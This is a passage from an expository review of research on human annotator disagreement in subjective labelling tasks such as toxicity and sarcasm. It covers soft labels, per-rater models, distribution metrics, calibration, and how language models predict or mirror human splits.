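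More raters would not solve the problem. A thousand people could produce the same 62 percent if 620 accepted only "toxic" and 380 accepted only "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no errors, one can recover θ from O only if the form has a separate option for every response set. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding an option such as "maybe" and telling raters to choose it whenever they find both answers reasonable. The DICES form has an "unsure" option, but a rater can be unsure without finding both answers reasonable.

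When only forced choices exist, researchers can try out different assumptions about what lies behind them. Guerdan and colleagues use a parameter β, the probability that a rater who did not choose "toxic" would nevertheless accept it. In the first case in the table, 8 of the 38 points that went to "not toxic" came from people who accept both, so β is 0.21. In the second case it is 32 ÷ 62, or 0.52. Adding these people back gives the same answer each time:

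0.62 + 0.21 × 0.38 = 0.70

0.38 + 0.52 × 0.62 = 0.70

Seventy percent of raters accept "toxic", whichever label the majority chose. But the correction depends on knowing β, which can't be determined from forced choices. Finding it requires asking at least some of the raters for every answer they would accept.

The model also assumes that, for a given text, everyone with the same response set makes errors and forced choices at the same rates. That is doubtful for toxicity. A professional moderator who accepts both answers may pick "toxic" to be safe, while someone who also accepts both but values the freedom to offend may pick "not toxic". Two groups with identical response sets could then produce different labels, and they would seem to differ in which answers they accept.

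Guerdan and colleagues developed the model to test language models as judges that replace human raters. The usual test compares a judge's single answer with the human majority. For the comment in the example, a judge that answers "not toxic" fails in the first case and passes in the second, although 70 percent of people accept its answer in both. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), the final version of the paper, tests 9 commercial language models on 11 real rating tasks. The judges selected by the usual tests performed up to 31 percent worse than those selected with response sets, though the typical gap was smaller.

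In earlier simulations with preset error rates, human raters' errors affected the choice of judge less than forced choices did. Human errors tend to lower every judge's score, so they often leave the ranking unchanged. Forced choices are more likely to change it because people and models may lean in opposite directions when both answers seem reasonable. Errors had a larger effect on estimates of how much toxic content there was.

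A model that disagrees with the majority may have misread the text, or it may have picked a second answer that most people also accept. Checking human labels for mistakes will not distinguish these cases if the raters' disagreement did not come from mistakes.

### Testing whether raters share one truth

Guerdan and colleagues treat all raters as equally prone to error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, drop that assumption and adapt methods that survey researchers and psychologists use to measure people's attitudes. They split the variation in labels into four parts, which they illustrate with invented remarks that two raters each judge twice:

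- **Item difficulty.** Both raters waver over "Oh, that's just perfect", because without context nobody can tell whether it is sarcastic.
- **Rater bias.** Both raters consider sarcasm offensive, but one regularly fails to notice it in remarks such as "Whatever you say, boss".
- **Situational noise.** One rater calls "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" offensive on one occasion because of tiredness or distraction, and later disowns the label.
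- **Relational alignment.** One rater always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and the other never does. Across many texts, raters who interpret things alike will tend to accept each other's labels.

Only the last is clearly disagreement in the sense that matters here. To measure it, a study needs raters who judge each other's labels, which is why Chew and colleagues reanalysed the VariErr data. They modelled the log-odds that one rater (the judge) accepts another's explained label (the labeller's) as a sum:

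log-odds of acceptance = constant + labeller + judge + item + labeller–judge pair

The test asks which of these terms varies most. If there is one shared truth and some items are simply hard, most of the variation should belong to the items. If raters have individual truths, the variation for labellers and for pairs should be much larger than the variation for items. The estimates were as follows:

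| Term | Variance | What a high value would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | Some raters accept more labels than others do |
| Item | 0.94 | Labels for some sentence pairs are harder to accept |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 | Some raters are especially ready to accept a particular person's labels |
| Labeller | 0.02 | Some raters' labels win less acceptance, whoever judges them |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the data better, but their results don't meet their own criterion, which requires the item variance to be far smaller than the pair and labeller variances. It is about four times the pair variance and nearly fifty times the labeller variance. Of the personal terms, only the judge variance is larger than the item variance, and it measures how much judges differ in strictness. By these estimates, a typical judge accepts about 90 percent of labels on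 a typical item, a strict one about three-quarters and a lenient one about 97 percent. Strictness alone doesn't show that the raters see different truths, since a strict teacher and a lenient one can give different marks and still agree on which essay is best.

The pair variance is closer to what we would expect from real differences in interpretation. But four raters give only 16 pairings, and in four of those the rater is judging their own labels. People may judge their own explanations more leniently, which would raise the pair variance even if the raters shared no outlook. Chew and colleagues add that two raters may accept each other's labels because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples. They describe the test as evidence for individual truths rather than proof.

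Chew and colleagues also fitted two simpler models. The first defined an error as a label that differed from the consensus, and the second as a label that the rater later rejected. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of an error in the first model and about a third lower odds in the second. They take this to mean that raters find their own ambiguous decisions coherent even when others disagree. However, part of the result follows from the definitions. An item counts as ambiguous if raters accepted more than one label for it, which is less likely when a rater rejects their own label.

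The estimate of situational noise is weaker still. Measuring it properly requires a rater to label the same text on several occasions, which nobody did for VariErr. Chew and colleagues instead scored each label twice, first by whether it matched the consensus and then by also considering the explanation, and treated the two scores as repeated trials. The variation between these scores reflects the effect of the scoring rule, not how often raters make mistakes.

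The framework is still useful for planning better data collection. A toxicity study could estimate all four parts if it had many raters, collected repeated labels and asked raters to judge each other's reasons. With only the labels in most datasets, a researcher can separate the effects of items from those of raters, but can't tell a rater's stable interpretation of a particular text from a momentary lapse, because both appear as a single unexpected label.

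### Inferring each rater's rules

Second rounds of labelling are expensive, and raters don't always know why they chose a label. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to work out each rater's reasons from the labels alone. For each rater, they train an annotator policy model, a simple set of rules that predicts which texts the rater will call unsafe.

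They first had GPT-4o list the words and phrases relevant to safety in BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and chatbot answers. They removed near-duplicates and merged related items ("bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition"), which left 483 concepts. An embedding model then marked about ten concepts as present in each text. They fitted one of two simple predictors to each rater's labels. One adds up the weights of the concepts in a text and predicts "unsafe" if the total is high enough. The other learns rules that combine concepts, such as "unsafe if the text mentions a weapon and gives instructions".

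Both predictors treat a text as safe unless some concept counts against it, and no concept can make a text safer. This keeps the rules readable and prevents odd ones such as "safe if it mentions food", but it also makes some reasonable policies awkward to express. A rater may excuse a slur because the speaker is reclaiming it or quoting it in a lesson, but the predictor can't subtract anything for that context. It would need a separate concept for hostile uses of the slur.

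Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on language models acting as raters before applying it to people. For five models that labelled answers about drugs and weapons, the predictors matched between 71 and 83 percent of labels on texts outside the training data. The researchers also created two artificial raters by telling GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one case and drugs as safe in the other. As expected, the rules recovered for the first rater relied more on drugs, and those for the second relied more on weapons.

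In a third test, GPT-4o edited texts to remove whatever the predictor had treated as unsafe. If the predictor captures the rater's real reasons, the rater should change their verdict too. The rater's and predictor's verdicts on the edited texts matched in most cases. But some edits only added a disclaimer, such as a note that the content was fictional.

These tests show that the method can find a large, consistent difference between raters. Smaller differences are harder to trust because the predictors were wrong on 17 to 29 percent of texts, while any two of the five language models disagreed on 10 to 20 percent. A difference between two raters' rules may therefore reflect how well the rules fit rather than how the raters judge the texts.

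To study human raters, Oesterling and colleagues used DICES-350 with a new list of concepts that included actions by the user and the chatbot, such as "model: changing the subject". They compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to the safety experts' verdicts and sorted the differences into three kinds.

The first kind is operational failure, where a rater misunderstands the task or carries it out badly. Some raters marked conversations unsafe when the user had written something harmful and the chatbot had answered safely, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. The second is policy ambiguity, where the instructions leave room for interpretation. Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and others objected to friendly follow-up questions about harmful topics. The experts called such replies safe, but the instructions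 were unclear on this point.

The third kind is value pluralism, where people hold different views about what is harmful. Oesterling and colleagues compared rules for demographic groups. In one conversation, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responds kindly before asking about Mount Everest. Under the rules for millennials, but not those for older raters, this reply counted as unsafe. In another, the chatbot suggests tea for a cough. Raters with a college education tended to call this suggestion unsafe, while those with less education tended to call it safe.

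To check whether such rules were meaningful, Oesterling and colleagues measured how often a group's distinctive rules applied to conversations that only that group had called unsafe. They usually did, but less so for white raters, whose rules often described conversations that other groups had also marked, so different rules don't always mean different standards. Some rules also combine three or four concepts to describe what may be a single conversation, and with only 350 conversations, a rule can easily fit by accident. Oesterling and colleagues warn against using the group rules to predict what any individual thinks.

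Some of the noise in the data also doesn't fit this scheme well. Oesterling and colleagues describe ratings from all 123 people, which would include the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues removed as unreliable. The method will produce rules even for a rater who clicks at random. Before interpreting a rater's rules, researchers should check how well the rules predict the rater's labels for other conversations, and preferably also whether the rater gives the same conversation the same label twice.

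People must use their own judgment to sort disagreements into the three kinds, and the rules only inform that judgment. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show which raters disagree and about what, but not why, and that the line between ambiguity and pluralism is often blurry. They cite a principle that a model should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Its wording is vague, but anyone who tried to clarify it would have to choose whose idea of freedom or equality to adopt.

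It can be similarly hard to tell a rater's error from a real disagreement. A rater who marks a polite reply to a racist user as unsafe may have judged the wrong speaker, or may believe that politeness towards racists is itself harmful. Both reasons produce the same label, so the only way to tell which applies is to ask the rater. Oesterling and colleagues classify the complaint about changing the subject as ambiguity, but it could also express a firm belief that a chatbot should confront prejudice. A clearer instruction would probably make the labels agree more in either case, but some raters might then be following a rule they don't believe in, as with Aroyo and Welty's detailed guidelines.

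## Whether models can learn how people will split

A model can copy human disagreement about a text only if the text contains signs that people will disagree, and the model has learned to recognize them. Some kinds of training label make these signs much easier to learn than others. Some common ways of scoring models also don't show whether a model has learned them.

### What each training target rewards

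Six of the ten raters called the Eastbrook comment hateful. Suppose a model gives "hateful" a probability of p. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, known as the loss. With the majority label, the usual penalty is −ln p, which reaches zero only when p is 1. With the soft label, the penalty is:

−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p is 0.6. The table gives both penalties for four predictions, along with a measure of distance explained below.

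| Model's probability of "hateful" | Penalty with the majority label | Penalty with the soft label | Manhattan distance from the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.20 |

Training on majority labels rewards a model for being nearly certain about a comment even when four in ten people disagree with the majority. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that this forces models into false confidence. But a model trained this way may still give intermediate scores if similar comments receive different majority labels. Suppose 60 percent of people would call each of many similar comments hateful. With three raters per comment, about 65 percent of the comments are labeled hateful, so the model's best prediction is 0.65. With 101 raters per comment, its best prediction is 0.98. Using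 more raters but keeping only the majority label therefore makes the model a worse guide to how people split.

A third option is to predict each rater's answer separately. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) gave the language model BERT one output layer, or head, for each of the 18 raters of the Gab Hate Corpus. The corpus contains 27,665 social media posts with about three ratings each, so the penalty counts only the heads of the raters who labelled each post. For the Eastbrook comment, a model whose ten heads all give "hateful" a probability of 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.67, the same as with the soft label. The model can reduce this penalty to almost zero by learning which six raters say "hateful".

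Davani and colleagues took a majority vote of the heads, one per rater, and compared it with the raters' majority. The F1 score was 59.5, against 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels, so keeping the disagreement did not lower the score. The results were less clear on an emotion dataset with 82 raters, where the heads did worse on four of six emotions. Some raters had never used certain labels in the training data, so their heads had no examples of those labels to learn from. With only the 53 most active raters, the heads did better on four emotions, but the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

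*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces this problem by grouping raters who tend to agree and training one model per group. It reports better results with this method than with majority labels or individual raters. Xu and Jurgens describe a model that represents each rater as a list of numbers and combines that list with a similar one for the text.

Soft labels are simpler and often work well. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large 2025 comparison in which two simple methods outperformed more complex ones. One used soft labels, and the other treated each rater's judgment as a separate training example. These methods are nearly the same. Training on ten copies of the Eastbrook comment, six labelled "hateful" and four "not hateful", produces exactly ten times the soft-label penalty.

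Some reported improvements are less impressive than they look. *Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) compared soft labels with majority labels on the Gab posts. With soft labels, the distance between the model's predictions and the raters' answers, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, fell from 0.388 to 0.052. But the model trained on majority labels had a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over both classes) of 48.6, about what it would get by calling every post "not hateful". On a dataset of abuse aimed at chatbots, where the majority-label model had learned more, soft labels reduced the distance only from 0.138 to 0.127 and lowered macro-F1 from 61 to 49.

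*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) is a cleaner test, though it uses images. New raters relabelled the data, and the study separated the benefit of correcting wrong majority labels from the benefit of soft labels. On ambiguous images, soft labels raised accuracy by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points beyond the gain from correcting labels.

### Scoring a predicted split

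Researchers have often scored predicted splits by cross-entropy, the soft-label penalty in the table. Even a perfect prediction scores 0.67 for the Eastbrook comment, but 0 for a comment on which everyone agrees, so a worse average may only mean that the raters disagreed more.

Manhattan distance avoids this by adding up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares. If the predicted share is 0.84 and the actual share is 0.60, the distance is |0.84 − 0.60| + |0.16 − 0.40| = 0.48. A perfect prediction always scores 0.

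On a graded scale, the distance between answers also matters. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, give the example of someone who replies "hi" to "hi!" Four raters scored the reply 1, 1, 2 and 3 for sarcasm on a scale from 1 to 6. Suppose two models each put half their probability on 1, but the first puts the rest on 4 and the second puts it on 6. Both predictions have a Manhattan distance of 1.0 from the raters' distribution, although the first is clearly closer to the raters' scores.

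Wasserstein distance reflects this difference. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) explains it as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. For the first model, this is 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75. For the second, it is 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75.

None of these measures tests whether a model can predict which raters will disagree. Six of ten raters called the Eastbrook comment hateful. A model could predict that number correctly but include in its six all four raters who did not. Its Manhattan distance would be 0, but it would be wrong about those four and about four of the six who did, a per-rater error of 0.8. Predicting "hateful" for every rater would give an error of only 0.4.

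A model can also do well on distance measures without learning which texts people disagree about. In the table, a prediction of 0.50 is closer to the raters than one of 0.84, even if the model gives 0.50 to every text. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) therefore recommends also checking whether a model ranks contested texts above agreed ones, which a constant prediction can't do.

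### Why ordinary calibration misleads

A model is usually called calibrated if it is right as often as its confidence implies. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this by grouping predictions with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. "Right" normally means matching the majority label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that this standard makes no sense when people disagree.

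Suppose raters split 60–40 in favor of "hateful" on each of 100 comments. A model that predicts 0.6 for every comment matches that split exactly. Its predictions also agree with the majority label every time, so its accuracy is 100 percent, but its confidence is 60 percent, which gives it an ECE of 0.40. A model that predicts 0.99 for every comment overstates the raters' agreement but has an ECE of 0.01.

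Baan and colleagues showed that this happens with real data. They used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged how each pair of sentences is related. They treated the raters' actual shares as the predictions of a perfect model. These had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model trained on the task. They then applied temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's predictions less extreme by the same factor. RoBERTa's ECE fell to 0.03, but its average distance from the raters' shares (half the Manhattan distance) fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, because although fewer predictions were badly wrong, fewer were almost exactly right.

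The dataset's makers chose these pairs because earlier raters had disagreed about them, so the conflict would be smaller in a dataset of mostly clear texts. ECE is still useful for a platform that bases decisions on majority votes and wants to know how often the model will match them.

### What the best trained systems achieve

LeWiDi (Learning with Disagreements) is a series of competitions for predicting how raters will split. The 2025 edition had 15 teams and two tasks: predicting the soft label for each text and predicting individual raters' answers. The table compares the lowest error in each task with a baseline that always gives the most frequent distribution or answer.

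| Dataset | What raters judged | Soft labels: best system | Soft labels: baseline | Individual answers: best system | Individual answers: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | Sarcasm in 7,036 replies, from 1 to 6 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| MultiPICo | Irony in 18,778 replies in nine languages, yes or no | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase dataset | Similarity of 500 pairs of questions, from −5 to 5 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
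| VariErr, first round | Logical relation in 500 pairs of sentences | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The soft-label scores are Wasserstein distances for the two graded datasets and Manhattan distances for the others, so they can't be compared across all four.

Irony detection is probably the closest of these tasks to judging toxicity, since many people give yes-or-no answers about short social media posts. The systems also improved on the baseline least in this task. The best system's estimate of the share of raters who saw irony was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. These figures are half the Manhattan distances, which count each gap twice when there are two answers. Only the winning system was significantly better than the baseline at predicting individual answers.

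The much larger improvements on the last two datasets may not carry over to other data. The same four people labelled every text and explained their answers, and the leading systems used these explanations. A system that can read why a rater chose a label needs to infer much less from the text. Most toxicity datasets contain no such explanations.

The overall winner, Opt-ICL, used a language model trained first on more than 40 datasets in which raters disagreed, then on each competition dataset. To predict a rater's answer, it included as many of that rater's earlier labels as possible in the prompt. These examples made a large difference to its predictions, while demographic information made almost none, as Orlikowski and colleagues also found. A smaller BERT-based system, twinhter, had the lowest errors on the last two datasets.

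All three top systems predicted individual answers, then combined them into soft labels. But every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show how well systems predict new raters' answers.

### Asking language models how people will split

Collecting many labels from each rater is expensive, so researchers have also tested whether language models can predict disagreement from general knowledge. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. They either asked a model what share of raters would give a label or asked for the most likely label ten times and counted the answers.

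Asking a model what share of raters would choose each label came closer to the raters' actual split than counting the model's repeated answers in 92.5 percent of comparisons. Counting repeated answers was usually better for predicting the majority label. This makes sense because each repeated answer is another guess at the majority label rather than an imitation of a different rater.

Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, whose developers had trained them on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. On texts that strongly divided the raters, the reasoning models did better in only 18 percent of comparisons. Ordinary models usually improved when prompted to reason step by step, so reasoning itself did not seem to be the problem. When the prompt contained no examples, the reasoning models did worse on average than ordinary models reasoning step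 by step on all five datasets, but on four of them they did better than ordinary models that answered at once. In a small sample of texts, Ni and colleagues found that the reasoning models usually worked as if every rater would apply the guidelines in the same way.

None of these models did well on the divisive texts. Between a third and half of the raters disagreed with the majority on each text, so always predicting 0.5 would come within 17 percentage points of the true share. The lowest average error for any group of language models was 19 points.

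A constant prediction cannot identify which texts in a random sample are contested. Ni and colleagues measured how well models identify them by correlating predicted variance with actual variance, where variance is p × (1 − p). For hate speech, the best language model reached 0.46, and a small model trained on thousands of human labels reached 0.55. For preferences between chatbot answers, the best language model reached 0.23, and the trained models were close to zero. The language models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

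Muscato, Li and colleagues (2026) compared prompts in *Seeing All Sides* and found that telling small models to consider several perspectives brought their predictions closer to the raters' answers. The best form of answer was a single label for three English datasets on hate speech and abuse, but usually a distribution or separate labels for data on sexism in Arabic and irony in Italian.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, report a more favorable result. They asked models and people what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They calculated the correct answers for 120 comments from the ratings of at least 50 members of each group. The three GPT models in their main comparison were more accurate than a single human estimator, even one who belonged to the group. Human estimators tended to underestimate these percentages.

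For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of ratings from three to five women. This is a fairly low standard, because so few ratings give only a rough idea of how a divided group splits. The result therefore mainly shows the limits of small rater samples, and is less informative about how well models understand a group.

The models also did worse for smaller and more specific groups. People were better than most models at predicting which comments non-binary people and men would judge differently. Reasoning often made the estimates worse here too, because models shifted from estimating what the group would say to judging whether the comment met a definition of toxicity.

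### Training a model's confidence to match disagreement

In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to give a label, a reason and a confidence score. The models first learned labels mainly from texts on which raters agreed and reasons mainly from texts on which they disagreed. They were then rewarded for good reasons and for confidence close to the share of raters who chose the label. For the Eastbrook comment, a model that answered "hateful" with confidence 0.84 would get a confidence reward of 0.76 out of 1, and one with confidence 0.60 would get the full 1.

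After training on majority labels alone, the models' confidence clustered near certainty. For offensive posts, one model's average error in predicting how raters split was 0.196 after this training and 0.160 after the full method. Adding only reasons and confidence scores to the training data achieved most of this improvement, lowering the error to 0.173. For sarcasm, the same change lowered the other model's error from 0.313 to 0.134, and the full method lowered it slightly further, to 0.126.

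What the models learned about disagreement transferred poorly. Before any training, one model's predictions for offensive posts correlated at 0.577 with the raters' shares. After the full training on sarcasm, the correlation fell to 0.532, although the model chose the correct label more often. It may have learned how certain raters split over sarcasm rather than how to recognize a contested text.

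### Categories that are sharper than people's

Models can also make the opposite error and separate categories that people let overlap. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) tested this with 270 short scenarios about 15 emotions. Seventy-two people in the United States and eight language models were asked to imagine being in a scenario and feeling a named emotion. They then rated the scenario from 1 to 11 on 17 questions, such as how pleasant it was or how much effort it required. These ratings place each scenario at a point in a 17-dimensional space, so the distances between emotions can be measured.

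All eight models gave more distinct ratings to different emotions than people did, and more similar ratings to scenarios about the same emotion. A simple classifier that identified the emotion from the ratings had a macro-F1 score of 0.26 on people's ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 on the models'. A second classifier, which only had to distinguish between two emotions, was right 76 percent of the time on people's ratings and 94 to 97 percent on the models'. It relied on about nine of the 17 questions for people's ratings, but only three or four for the models'.

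Part of the difference could come from how the human data were combined. Each scenario had fewer than four ratings per question, and the raters used the scale differently, so any one person's categories may be sharper than the combined ones. According to the study, its results hold after controls for sampling noise. The models' categories also remained sharper when the prompt didn't name the emotion. Telling the models to answer as people of different nationalities made almost no difference. Assigning them personalities blurred the categories somewhat but made the ratings less like those of people.

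The study used answers rather than activations, and emotions are not disputed in the same way as toxicity. Still, it gives a reason not to treat low overlap between categories as a sign of a good model. People's answers about insult and disrespect in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus are strongly correlated, so a model that clearly separated the two would misrepresent how people use them.

### Why a model's uncertainty is not human disagreement

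A model can give two comments the same 0.6 probability of being hateful for different reasons. It may be predicting that 60 percent of people will call the first one hateful, while being fairly unsure about the second, on which everyone agrees, perhaps because the comment contains unfamiliar slang.

In Davani and colleagues' results, the model's heads sometimes split over posts on which the raters agreed. All the raters who labelled the post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" called it hateful, but only 44 percent of the heads did. None of the raters who labelled "I am beginning to think being straight is misconduct" called it hateful, but 56 percent of the heads did. Only about three of the 18 raters labelled each post, so the others might have disagreed, but it is hard to believe that most of them would have called the first post not hateful.

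Across the whole dataset, the variance among the heads averaged 0.049 when their majority matched the raters' majority and 0.170 when it didn't. High variance therefore indicated the model's mistakes as well as disagreement among people.

A model may also be confident about a case that divides people, because it learned from majority labels that hid the split. Even a model that predicts the raters' answers perfectly may be reproducing their mistakes and forced choices along with their real differences, because soft labels contain all three. The same applies to reward models that predict a distribution of human preferences.

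To interpret a model's uncertainty, researchers need several people's answers about the same texts, including some texts on which people agree. If the model also gives middling scores to the texts people agree on, it has not learned where people disagree.

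## Sorting a model's wrong answers

A large set of wrong answers, unlike a single one, can at least partly show whether a model is confused or is copying a minority of raters, because the two causes should produce different patterns of errors. Researchers can ask four questions about the errors, including whether they persist on the agreed subset, meaning the texts that all raters labeled the same way.

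| Question about the errors | If the model copies human disagreement | If the model is confused | What else could give the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they fall on texts that divide people? | Mostly | Often on other texts too | A text trips up people and models for different reasons |
| Do they persist on the agreed subset? | Rarely | Often | Too few raters to show that people really agree |
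| Do they run in one direction only? | Only if people's labels lean the same way | Often, and differently from model to model | A skewed reference label or an obscure label name |
| Do they shrink when someone clarifies the definition? | Yes, if people's disagreement shrinks too | Less than people's disagreement does | The new instructions impose an arbitrary rule |

### Errors on texts that divide people

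Even a model that perfectly copied a human rater would make most of its errors on texts that divide raters. If raters split three to two on a text, a model that answers like a randomly chosen rater will contradict the majority 40 percent of the time. A concentration of errors on such texts is therefore to be expected, and the number of errors on other texts is more informative.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean collected the data for such a count in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a campaign message attacks an opponent or whether a United Nations speech treats climate change as a security threat. The three, all doctoral students, labelled 100 texts per task without discussing them. They gave the same codebook (the written definition and rules) to 13 language models, from Mistral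 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Agreement among the three raters ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. On the seven tasks where the raters agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B agreed with them at an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the raters' alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at an alpha between 0.29 and 0.44.

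To compare individual texts, Nakamura and colleagues set aside each of the three raters in turn. They called a text clear if the other two raters agreed and ambiguous if they disagreed, then checked how often the models matched the rater who had been set aside. In the more reliable tasks, the match rate was 0.89 for clear texts and 0.66 for ambiguous ones. In the less reliable tasks, the rates were 0.81 and 0.65.

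This method counts some divided texts as clear. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, one of them is alone, and setting that person aside leaves two who agree. The 0.66 is therefore the models' agreement with the majority on divided texts, while the 0.89 includes cases in which they had to match a lone dissenter. The more reliable tasks had 565 unanimous texts and 135 divided ones. Each unanimous text gives three clear comparisons and each divided text gives one, so:

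0.89 × 1,830 = 1,695 × a + 135 × 0.34

Here *a* is how often the models agreed with the raters on unanimous texts, and 0.34 is how often they matched a dissenter. Solving for *a* gives about 0.93. The table shows the results for both groups of tasks, counting any answer that contradicts the majority as an error. These results are estimates because the published rates are rounded averages.

| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
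|---|---|---|
| Unanimous texts | 565 | 440 |
| Divided texts | 135 | 260 |
| Error rate on unanimous texts | 7% | 10% |
| Error rate on divided texts | 34% | 35% |
| Share of all errors that fall on unanimous texts | 45% | 32% |

The models erred several times as often on texts that divided the raters, as we would expect if they had copied human disagreement. But between a third and a half of their errors were on texts where all three raters agreed. Some of these errors may be model confusion, but three raters can easily agree on a text that other competent people would label differently. If one in ten competent people would dissent on each of these texts, all three raters would still give the majority answer 73 percent of the time, and a model that perfectly copied human judgment would contradict that answer 10 percent of the time.

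Nakamura and colleagues attribute the shared difficulty to ambiguity in the texts and codebooks. Rater inexperience doesn't seem to explain it, because even experts disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. Five subject experts labelled texts for two of the tasks, and agreed with one another 93 percent of the time where the models agreed most, but only 60 percent where the models agreed least.

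People and models can also find the same texts difficult for reasons other than real ambiguity. Some of the texts break off or contain corrupted characters, which would hinder any reader. Models also learn from what people write, so they may pick up people's shortcuts, such as treating any mention of survival as a security threat. Both would then have trouble with the same speeches, even if a careful reading left only one defensible answer. The codebooks were also not independent of the models, since GPT-5.5 helped write them and was then included in the comparison.

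### Disagreement among models as a sign of ambiguity

If models disagree with one another about the texts that divide people, researchers can find ambiguous texts before anyone has labelled them. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement among the 13 models on a scale from 0, when all give the same answer, to 0.5, when they split evenly. In the more reliable tasks, disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts where people were unanimous and 0.250, roughly the value for an 11–2 split among the models, on texts where people were divided.

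They also recruited 165 online workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one task. Half were the texts on which the models agreed most, and half were those on which they agreed least. The workers too disagreed more about the texts that divided the models, with disagreement on the same scale averaging 0.38, against 0.24 for the other half. This was so even though the workers were less careful or less practised than the doctoral students, and agreed with the students less than the models did (an average alpha of 0.20 against 0.33).

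A single model's answers are a less dependable sign of human disagreement. When Nakamura and colleagues tried 64 versions of the prompt on seven open models, six gave more varied answers to divided texts than to unanimous ones. Asking the same question ten times worked less well. GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer at least once on 41 percent of divided texts and 11 percent of unanimous ones, but four of the seven models showed no clear difference between the two groups.

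*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that answers varied more between models from different providers than between models from the same provider. The researchers used six models from six providers to apply 30 labels to remarks in tutoring sessions. The models' F1 score against expert labels was 0.66 for the ten labels on which they disagreed least and 0.30 for the ten on which they disagreed most. The models were thus less accurate on the labels they disagreed about more, but low accuracy alone does not show that competent people would dispute those labels.

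Agreement among models is much weaker evidence that a text is clear. Even if 13 models all call an insult harmless, people may be divided about it. Models share mistakes even on questions with a right answer. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would pick the same one a third of the time, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports one closely related pair that did so 97 percent of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Choosing models from different developers helps only a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that it made errors less correlated but hardly changed how often two models accepted the same false claim.

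Disagreement among models can also come from the answer format. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) compares 24 models on multiple-choice questions. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in their errors was a preference for certain answer letters, which persisted when Ali reordered the options. This pattern depended mostly on one very small model. Researchers who use such disagreement to find contested texts should therefore vary the order of the options and exclude models that can't follow the instructions.

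### Errors on texts that people agree about

*Rethinking Ground Truth* gives an example of model confusion on a question that people mostly agreed on. Its raters answered five questions about 300 TikTok posts connected with a state election in Saxony. They mostly agreed on whether a post concerned Saxony (an alpha of 0.74) but not on whether it was intolerant (0.48). On the Saxony question, the smallest Gemma 3 model found 93 percent of the relevant posts, but only 27 percent of the posts it selected were relevant. The largest Qwen 2.5 model had an F1 score of 0.84, twice that of the Gemma model. Since people and a stronger model could both answer the question, human disagreement can't explain most of the small model's errors.

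Errors between categories with similar meanings are harder to interpret. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked models which of ten values a short Russian text expressed. The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged them in a circle with compatible motives side by side. Universalism (concern for all people and for nature) is next to benevolence (concern for the people close to you).

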